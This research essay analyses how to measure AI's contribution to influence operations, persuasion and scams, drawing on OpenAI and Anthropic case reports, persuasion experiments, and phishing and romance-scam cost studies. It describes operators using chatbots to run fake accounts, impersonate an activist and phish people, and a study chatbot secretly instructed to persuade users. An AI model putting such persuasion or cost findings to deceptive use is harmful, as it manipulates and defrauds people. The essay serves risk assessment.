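As with the hackers, early bans make some operations look weaker than they might have become. Anthropic removed several, including the French network, before they could build an audience.

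When a campaign has low reach, some investigators look at what its operators built. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with a website full of research and an index scoring countries on their sovereignty. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three but argued that its infrastructure mattered more than its audience. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, agrees and concludes that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations.

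The infrastructure is a reason to take the operators seriously, but it is weak evidence of uplift. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, which takes no AI to produce. ChatGPT's main contribution was the social media posts advertising the site, most of which drew few views. Brandt's point about language is stronger, since AI let the operators promote the institute without the mistakes that used to expose foreign campaigns.

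### Operations that don't need a crowd

Using the Breakout Scale to judge an operation assumes that its operators want their message to spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial operator that apparently did not. The operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. Nothing went viral, but the operator wanted long-term engagement and promoted moderate political views.

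The Hacker News (2025) adds that at least four campaigns pushed narratives about Europe, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya. The operator told the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. That instruction makes sense for accounts meant to stay in a community for months, but little sense for spam. Anthropic argued that investigators needed new methods, alongside the Breakout Scale, to evaluate operations built on relationships and community membership.

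Some evidence suggests that such methods are spreading. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* analyses pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and reports that operators are making their accounts behave more like people rather than flooding the site with content.

An operation can also target a handful of people. In a September 2026 case that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realize they were talking to an impersonator. They also used almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because the group distributed its content through its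 own media and amplifier accounts. This applies the scale correctly, but the rating reflects almost nothing about the effect on the deceived contacts.

Harassment is an even clearer case. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and other critics. In one report, the user's unit counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments. The posts failed as mass propaganda, but some of the operators' work targeted individuals. The operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos for one living dissident, and to have filed thousands of false complaints to get another's account restricted. OpenAI found posts matching the first claim and confirmed that X had restricted the second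 dissident's account, though it couldn't establish why.

A threat can work even if only its target reads it. If the operators want to silence someone, the relevant reach is the victim's, which they are trying to reduce. The case therefore shows that measuring the reach of the operators' posts can miss serious harm. It doesn't establish how much, if at all, AI worsened the harassment. The fake obituary circulated in 2023, and the posts that OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from its models.

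Operators may even write for software to read. If a chatbot picks up a false claim from an obscure website and repeats it to its users, the website's traffic will understate how many people saw the claim. The French network designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings. That might also make chatbots more likely to find the articles, but Anthropic doesn't report that any chatbot did.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 proposal, tries to cover these cases. It keeps the Breakout Scale for operations that seek virality and adds individuals' interactions with AI, integration into communities, and information inherent to AI models. The accurate measurement it promises is ambitious, because much of the evidence is in private messages, and an investigator who reads them all still has to work out what the victims would have thought otherwise.

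### Why investigators still count reach

Replacing reach as the outcome variable lets people describe almost any failed operation as a patient one. If nobody shares the posts, they can say the operators were building relationships. That explanation cannot be tested without some observable sign of those relationships.

Anthropic's 2025 case has this weakness. "Engaged with tens of thousands" of real accounts may only describe what the fake accounts did. For example, 100 fake accounts could approach 30,000 real ones by contacting 300 each, even if nobody replied. Anthropic doesn't say how many real accounts replied or kept talking, so its figure is closer to a count of attempts than to a measure of success.

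Claims about influence also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) says that fake accounts run by GoLaxy, a Chinese company, "listened, learned, and persuaded", and reports that an internal dossier listed 117 members of the US Congress as targets. A list of targets is evidence of whom the operators wanted to influence, but it doesn't show that they influenced anyone.

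Operators who sell their services have a reason to exaggerate their reach. One of Anthropic's September 2026 cases involved a Turkish company that marketed a "military-grade" election platform aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts. Its software let the user set how many artificial views each target should receive, and its dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one official. Anthropic couldn't verify those figures and found no evidence that the content had reached authentic communities. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale. A researcher who trusted the dashboard would have reported a huge success, so the scale is useful here because it requires evidence that outsiders picked up the message.

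So investigators should keep the scale and add measures that fit the operation. For one built on relationships, they could count how many real users replied to the fake accounts, how many conversations lasted for weeks, and how often private groups let the accounts in. Social media companies hold much of this data. (It still wouldn't show whether anyone's opinions changed, which researchers have tested in experiments.)

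### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Some sceptics expect low reach because AI makes propaganda easier to produce, and production was never the hard part. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that distribution is the main bottleneck for influence operations, and that generative AI doesn't make distribution cheaper. They examined WIRED's collection of 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make anyway. They recommend paying more attention to why people want misinformation and less to how much of it there is.

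Simon and Altay (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They find that the large effects many people had predicted didn't appear in 2024, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is better than an inference from low reach alone because they asked what each item would have cost without AI. "Fish Food" lacks this kind of comparison. But their collection consists of known political content, so it is unlikely to include private conversations or quiet harassment. Making thousands of fakes without AI can also be expensive even when making one is cheap.

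The sceptics' argument also treats AI mainly as a way to make content, but operators have since used it for distribution too. In Anthropic's 2025 case, operators used Claude to choose what the fake accounts should do, and the Turkish company used Claude to build software that ran its accounts and helped them avoid detection. So far, this seems to have given operators more accounts but not much of an audience. The argument therefore still holds for mass propaganda if the main limit is people's attention rather than the labour of posting.

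*Generative Propaganda* (2025) also challenges the sceptics, disputing the emphasis on quality, cost and distribution as the constraints that define how people use deepfakes. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. It also finds that social context is a key bottleneck on whether content resonates or spreads. This seems very similar to what Kapoor and Narayanan call demand, so the disagreement may be smaller than it appears. These creators also work largely in the open, so their reasons for using AI may not apply to covert operators.

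The 2024 evidence may also be incomplete. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes researchers who set out to build an archive of political AI content because press coverage had focused on deepfakes of national politicians. They wanted to include smaller races, where some people expected AI to matter more.

No one has a good record of influence operations before AI. Lai and colleagues point out that most earlier work consists of separate case studies that have never been put into a common form. They reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, and only nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off experiments or surveys on narrow topics.

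Nimmo's 2020 paper does allow one rough comparison. He found no sign that substantial numbers of real users had reacted to Spamouflage. In late 2025, OpenAI traced a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, that used some AI-generated cartoons and a similar choice of platforms to Spamouflage's. Its tweets typically drew no engagement, and none of the YouTube videos OpenAI identified had more than four views. If these are the same sort of operators, AI doesn't seem to have solved their difficulty in reaching people. The comparison is rough because platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days and may have become better at catching such accounts since 2020. It also leaves out how many people each campaign needed. If AI let a team of ten do what once took a hundred, the operators gained a lot even if they reached no more people.

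## What changes when persuasion is measured by changed opinions or behaviour?

Since investigators can rarely tell whether a live operation changed anyone's mind, most of the evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from experiments.

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers ask volunteers how strongly they agree with a policy, then randomly assign some of them to read an article or chat with an AI that argues for one side. A control group reads nothing or chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the policy again, and the gap between the groups' ratings estimates the effect. Researchers can skip the first rating, but it makes the estimate more precise by letting them adjust for people's initial opinions. Some experiments also record an action, such as signing a petition or donating money.

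Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, ran an early experiment of this kind in December 2021 with 8,221 American adults and GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They took six articles from covert campaigns that others had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. Each topic had a thesis, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians. Among people who read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with its thesis, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles.

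GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points compared with no article, but by 3.9 points less than the original human propaganda did. Goldstein and colleagues also estimated that a propagandist who improved GPT-3's instructions and picked the best of its three articles on each topic would get 52.7% agreement, more than the originals got. That figure is probably too high, because they used the survey results themselves to identify the best articles. A propagandist would have to choose without those results, and the top article's score is partly due to chance.

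### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Five years later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

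To give the human debaters a good chance, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion by roughly 13 points compared with the control group, more than any human group did.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points on the 0–100 scale) | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
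| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many participants who had opposed a proposal ended up supporting it. This scale doesn't measure that, so a 13-point shift doesn't mean that 13 people in 100 changed sides. AI converted 48% of the initial opponents and the human groups converted between 24% and 34%, an average lead of 16.5 points for AI. That lead is at least twice as large as any in the table, even though the conversations were the same.

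AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. AI's uplift per conversation was large in these experiments, but the AI only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed. The rules of the chat may also have held the humans back, since they could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A troll farm with prepared answers would not face these limits.

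The fourth experiment measured how much money people donated. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had previously raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. This is better evidence than a survey answer because giving cost people something, though at most a pound they had only just received.

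### One experiment, two headlines

All these participants discussed the topic because researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what happens when the topic has to come up by itself. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it as an everyday assistant for four weeks. The researchers then split them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

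- The stealth group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. To make these effects easier to picture, Velez and colleagues treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote, counting neutral answers as no. Stealth persuasion moved that vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point effect can't be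 distinguished from zero, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

A newspaper could accurately report that a chatbot argued with people for two months and barely persuaded them, or that one chat with an AI swung a vote by 21 points, and both reports would describe the same policy and the same pool of voters. The first is about whether a company could quietly steer its users by adding an instruction, and the second is about what happens once someone hears out an argument.

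Some of the tenfold gap arises because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income to the stealth group. The topic came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Adjusting for people who never got an argument from the assigned side doubles the stealth effect, to 0.068. The rarity of mentions therefore explains a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about five.

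The rest probably comes from dose and timing. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose chats had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099, but that subgroup isn't random, so the number is only suggestive. The gap between 1 point and 21 therefore partly reflects how recently people had seen the arguments.

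This result is also easy to misapply to covert propaganda, because "stealth" means something different there. The chatbot's users knew they were talking to an AI but didn't know what it was trying to do. Propagandists mainly hide who they are, and a fake activist can argue for a cause openly. Hiding the speaker's identity may reduce persuasiveness only slightly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot presenting itself as human was about as persuasive as one presenting itself as an AI. For someone running fake accounts, the 21-point result may be the more relevant of the two, provided that real people write back.

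### Would anyone choose to talk to it?

The limited evidence suggests that few people will talk to a chatbot long enough to be persuaded outside a survey experiment. Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote two or more messages. In the same team's survey experiment, a chatbot had raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points. If that effect had carried over in full to those 73 people, the advertisement would have changed the minds of nine or ten of them.

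An advertisement is a poor model of some influence operations, though, because their targets don't have to be talked into a political conversation. Operators can reply to people who are already arguing about politics online, and in one of Anthropic's cases the targets thought they were talking to an activist they knew. No experiment here measured how often such people would answer a stranger.

People may also resent being persuaded. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research forces exposure on participants and ignores whether they regard AI outreach as legitimate. Velez and colleagues found a small penalty. Their stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. That penalty would matter more to a company than to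 a propagandist with disposable accounts.

### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated the policies again. Among these people, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 points. That lead is more informative than the ratio of the two effects, which rose from less than two to almost five but is nearly meaningless with a denominator so close to zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could not detect any remaining effect on donations.

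Other experiments show a similar decline. The 13-point effect that Chen and colleagues found on tuition fell to about 5 points five weeks later. In a pilot for the stealth study, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey to check how long the effects on basic income lasted, but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the 21-point effect remained after a week.

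How long the effect must last depends on the attacker's goal. A fraudster who wants a donation needs it to last a few minutes, while someone trying to swing an election needs it to last until people vote. Propagandists can also repeat their message, which might keep opinions from drifting back. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but calculated that detecting a build-up over several doses would take an unrealistic number of participants. The stealth study did deliver repeated doses, and people with more predicted openings for the topic were no more persuaded, but those doses were very weak.

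Surveys that record only which side people are on can also miss an effect. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to make them more confident failed. For an operation meant to spread doubt, this could be a success even if nobody switched sides.

### Do changed opinions lead to action?

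Researchers often use opinions as a stand-in for behaviour, which is harder to observe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested that shortcut in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

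The strategies that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the correlation between their effects on opinion and on signing was only 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

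The correlation across the eight strategies doesn't show that opinions and behaviour are unrelated. It is calculated across strategies, so it doesn't describe how any one person's opinions relate to their actions. With only eight strategies, the usual formula also gives a wide confidence interval, from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could be strong in either direction.

I find nothing in the results, however, to rescue opinion change as a complete measure, because the two effects appeared in different people.

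Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An operation could therefore succeed by only getting its existing sympathisers to act, and an opinion survey would show no effect.

The size of a behavioural effect also depends on what the AI asks people to do. In the first petition experiment, the models asked for a signature, but participants could also give part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised giving by 4.9% of the bonus, compared with 21.3% in the contest with the canvassers, where Claude asked for money.

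### From people reached to lasting change

Putting these outcomes in order gives a chain:

lasting change = people reached × share who engage × opinion change among them × share of the change that persists

This adapts the expected-harm model to propaganda. The first two links determine the number of real attempts at persuasion, the third is roughly a success rate, and the fourth partly determines how much each success matters. The Breakout Scale relates to the first link. Most persuasion experiments measure the third and fix the second at 100% by paying people to take part.

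The table compares three imaginary operations, and all its numbers are hypothetical. "Opinion change" means the net share of people who come to support a policy.

| | Human team | AI, equally persuasive, ten times the reach | AI, 50% more persuasive, same reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People reached | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| People who engage (1%) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Opinion change | 8 points | 8 points | 12 points |
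| People persuaded at first | 80 | 800 | 120 |
| Still persuaded after six months (15%) | 12 | 120 | 18 |

An experiment that compared the human team with the equally persuasive AI, one conversation at a time, would correctly find no difference. But that AI leaves ten times as many people persuaded as the human team does, and nearly seven times as many as the AI that is more persuasive per conversation. Equal persuasiveness means there is no uplift in the third link, but the total number of people persuaded can still increase through the other links.

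Real operations may well differ most in how many people they reach. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If so, most experiments study the factor that varies less, persuasiveness.

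But AI doesn't automatically bring the extra reach that the middle column assumes. If people tired of the messages and only 0.2% engaged, the operation in that column would persuade 24 people, twice the human team's total instead of ten times. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan, Velez and colleagues, 2026) predicts limits of this kind. It expects that most people will continue to consume little political news and that durable change in public opinion will remain difficult at scale.

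Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in their study of DC Weekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. (Their paper is also called *Generative Propaganda* but is unrelated to the study of deepfake creators.) The site began rewriting its stories with GPT-3 in September 2023, and its daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier period before the switch. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets were persuasive, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, which is broadly consistent with Goldstein and colleagues' experiment.

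If each new article found as many readers as the old ones had, the site's total effect would also have grown about 2.4-fold. Wack and colleagues had no readership figures, so the assumption of equal readership is a guess. They also could not rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time. The baseline was unusual because before GPT-3 the operators had copied articles from other outlets, which takes very little work. The operators may have gained as much from a wider choice of stories as from higher volume, since they could now take a story from Fox News or Russian state media and have the model rewrite it with the slant they wanted.

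## What can attackers' costs reveal that success rates hide?

A click rate or a shift in opinion describes what happens after an attacker makes an attempt, but not what the attempt cost. For attackers who want money, cost often determines whether they try at all.

Suppose a fraudulent message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing in $1,000, so each message is worth $0.10 on average. If a message costs $0.20 to write and send, a fraudster who sends a million of them spends $200,000 to take about $100,000 from 100 victims, and loses about $100,000. If AI lowers the cost to $0.05, the same million messages cost $50,000 and earn about $50,000 in profit. The success rate hasn't changed, so a study that measured only success rates would find no uplift. But the lower cost gives a sensible fraudster, who would otherwise have sent nothing, a reason to send as many messages as possible.

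A profit-seeking attacker acts when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. In the model of expected harm, crossing that threshold raises the number of attempts, so a small saving can matter more than a large one. Suppose a fraudster's message works once in 10,000 attempts and earns $1,000 when it does, an average of $0.10 a message. Cutting the cost of a message from $0.20 to $0.12 still leaves the fraudster with a loss, but cutting it from $0.12 to $0.08 makes the fraud profitable. At $0.05, the fraudster can also break even on victims who would lose only $500 each, or with a sloppier message that works once in 20,000 attempts. The same calculation applies to hacking agents, which cost money to run whether or not they break in.

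The success rate is a better outcome variable than cost for attackers who value one target very highly, because cost matters less to them. The hackers who phished John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, could have justified weeks of work on a single email.

### The same click rate at a different price

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured both success and cost. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected to receive marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of phishing email and recorded who clicked a harmless link. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

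AI gave no uplift over experts in click rate, though the "on par" finding is imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −28 to +27 points. The resources required differed much more. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, while the AI did the same job for about four cents.

Heiding and colleagues then estimated profits. They assumed that a successful fraud pays $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff. They found no credible payoff rate for criminals, so they used the median rate at which legitimate online marketing turns visitors into customers. Their inputs imply the following for each email, with labour priced at the average US wage.

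| | Human expert | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected revenue | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Labour | $17.28 (30 minutes) | $0.58 (1 minute) |
| Other costs | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit | −$15.55 | $1.09 |

As in the fraudster example, revenue is almost equal but only the AI makes a profit. But the cost model counts 30 minutes of the experts' labour for every recipient, and in the experiment they sent one email to their whole group. If that email took 30 minutes to write, the labour came to about $0.70 per recipient, and the experts would have made roughly $1.00 on each, nearly as much as the AI. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to fail with larger and more varied groups. AI's cost advantage depends on that prediction, which is plausible but which they didn't test.

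The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, as the researchers acknowledge. At US wages, about three and a half minutes of work per click would wipe out the AI's profit. The researchers also estimate that building the tool costs $16,120, which a phisher on Russian wages would recover after 10,213 emails at the median conversion rate, or 54,123 at the lowest rate they considered. Coding agents have probably cut the development cost since 2024, and if it fell to a tenth, the number of emails needed to recover it would also fall to a tenth.

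The paper's headline estimate is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. I would ignore the ratio, because human experts made a profit in only one of the six modelled cases ($6 an hour, against $339 with AI) and lost money in the other five.

Later reports of click rates don't show whether AI makes phishing more profitable. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey of research on AI agents and security, cites a click rate of 46.67% for emails written by agents and describes it as much higher than the rate for traditional phishing. An attacker deciding whether to switch would still need to know what each email cost and how many clicks led to money.

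### When AI works better but people are cheaper

In one study of romance scams, AI raised the success rate without making human labour obsolete. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

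Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, many of them trafficking victims whom criminal syndicates had forced to work there. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models by use, which gave the syndicates a reason to keep their staff that those percentages don't show. The workers did use AI, and all 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. But the researchers received no reports of a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

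That cost barrier may not last. Model prices can fall, and police raids on compounds make human labour riskier and more expensive. Syndicates could then switch to AI even if it became no better at deceiving people.

In February 2026, OpenAI published some field evidence on revenue from a scam it called "Date Bait". The operators, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. An AI chatbot talked to the men first, and people using ChatGPT joined in later. OpenAI thought, based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, that they might be handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day.

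OpenAI could not verify those figures. The scammers' reports to their managers also included estimates of how much more they could extract from each target, which are not income. Even accurate revenue figures would not show whether the operation was profitable. Suppose an operation takes in $5,000 a day, spends $3,000 on advertisements, and employs 50 people at $60 a day each. It loses $1,000 a day. If AI lets it do the same work with 25 people, it makes a profit of $500 a day. Revenue is "thousands of dollars a day" in both cases, and OpenAI had no record of the same group's earnings before it used AI.

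### A large saving on a small item

OpenAI also judged that paid advertisements were a key driver of engagement in "Date Bait". If an operation spends most of its money on reaching people, cheaper writing does little to reduce its total costs. The table shows an invented propaganda budget in which writing accounts for 10% of the total.

| Item | Before AI | Writing costs half as much | Writing is free |
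| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Accounts and software | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Advertising and placement | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Management and moving money | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $95,000 | $90,000 |

If writing makes up 10% of an operation's budget, halving its cost saves the operation 5%, and eliminating it would save only 10%. A study of writing costs alone would correctly report a saving of 50%. If writing made up 80% of the budget, the same halving would save the operation 40%.

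Staff numbers are an unreliable substitute for a budget. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar held scripted conversations with targets. If most of them were trafficked and barely paid, those conversations could account for much less than 87% of spending. The syndicate also has to pay for premises and protection, and it has to launder what it steals.

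The best-known estimate of AI's savings for propagandists covers only writing. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms to estimate that a human-written post cost about $0.44, with a range from $0.06 to $1.91. Musser assumed that most operators would have a person check the AI's drafts, which gives:

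cost per usable post = (cost of checking a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Suppose checking a draft is five times as fast as writing a post, so checking costs about 9 cents, and generating the draft costs 1 cent. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 20 cents, 55% less than writing one by hand. If only a quarter are usable, each usable post costs about 39 cents and the saving falls to 11%. Using the full model, Musser found that AI began to save money when roughly 25% of drafts were usable, and could save up to 70% if it was highly reliable.

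Those results are from 2023, but cheaper models alone would barely change them, because most of the remaining cost is human checking. Without that checking, the cost per post falls to about a cent. Anthropic's 2025 case, in which Claude both wrote comments and decided how fake accounts should react to posts, suggests that some operators have moved toward working without human checkers.

Even a 98% saving on writing may be small compared with the cost of the whole operation. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election. Musser's sources suggest that the agency's Twitter staff wrote at least five tweets an hour, so five full-time writers could have produced 1,000 tweets a week.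 The comparison is crude because the items included blogs and memes, and the staff may have done uncounted work. Still, it suggests that most of the payroll paid for work other than writing short posts.

In a proposal from the "Fish Food" operation, too, writing posts would be a small part of the cost. A user asked ChatGPT to edit a plan for interfering in an African election through local agents and large events as well as online work. OpenAI reported a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project it saw. At Musser's price, 100,000 human-written posts would cost $44,000, about 7% of that. The proposal was a sales pitch, and OpenAI found no sign of the work on the ground, but a client who bought it would be paying mostly for people and events.

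### Output when the accounts are secret

Outsiders rarely see an operation's accounts, so they may have to infer cost from output. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site whose output rose 2.4-fold, but they had no financial figures. The cost per article fell by 58% if the site's budget stayed the same, but didn't fall if the budget grew as much as output. Rewriting articles with AI may even have raised the cost of each one, since the site had mostly copied its articles before.

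The operators did benefit from that spending. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and readers in the survey experiment found the site about as credible as before. The AI also seems to have scored articles from other outlets to help choose which to rewrite, a job that would otherwise take an editor's time.

The speed with which operators recover from exposure is another clue to their costs. The BBC identified DC Weekly as part of a Russian operation in December 2023, and several sites that used the same methods appeared within months. If operators can replace a site cheaply, taking one down does them little damage. Investigators could track the time from exposure to replacement even when they know nothing about the operators' budget.

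### What does it cost to persuade one person?

Chen and colleagues (2025) combined persuasion and cost by dividing the price of a conversation by the share of people it persuades. Conversations with unpaid participants recruited through Meta advertisements cost $3.68 each, including about $0.05 to run the AI. The researchers assumed that a conversation leaves 5% of people persuaded, based on how much of the effect in their survey experiment remained after five weeks. This gives a cost of about $74 per person persuaded. The figure was $48 with participants from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. They estimated $100 for ordinary campaign advertisements.

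The comparison with advertisements depends heavily on uncertain assumptions about how much of each survey effect would persist in the real world. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect but that advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per person and make it far cheaper than the chatbot. The 100% assumed for the chatbot may also be too high, given how little Velez and colleagues' chatbot changed opinions during everyday use.

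The breakdown of the $3.68 is more informative than the final ranking. Nearly all of it went to finding someone willing to listen, so free AI would reduce the $74 cost per person by only about a dollar. More persuasive AI would reduce it much more. If it doubled the lasting effect to 10%, the cost per person would halve to about $37.

Newer models may be making persuasion cheaper. In July, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reported that a journal had published the cost study, with a range of $48 to $75. But the study's experiments used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were only about as persuasive as the human videos and advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The old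 cost estimates are therefore probably too high for current models, unless finding listeners has become more expensive.

The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much the audience can cost. They paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute chat that raised a few extra pence. The AI raised about three times as much, almost certainly at a tiny fraction of that labour cost. But the researchers also paid the listeners about £12 an hour, or £2 for ten minutes. A fundraiser who had to pay for an audience at that rate would lose money with either persuader. (With donations capped at £1, these figures say little about ordinary fundraising.)

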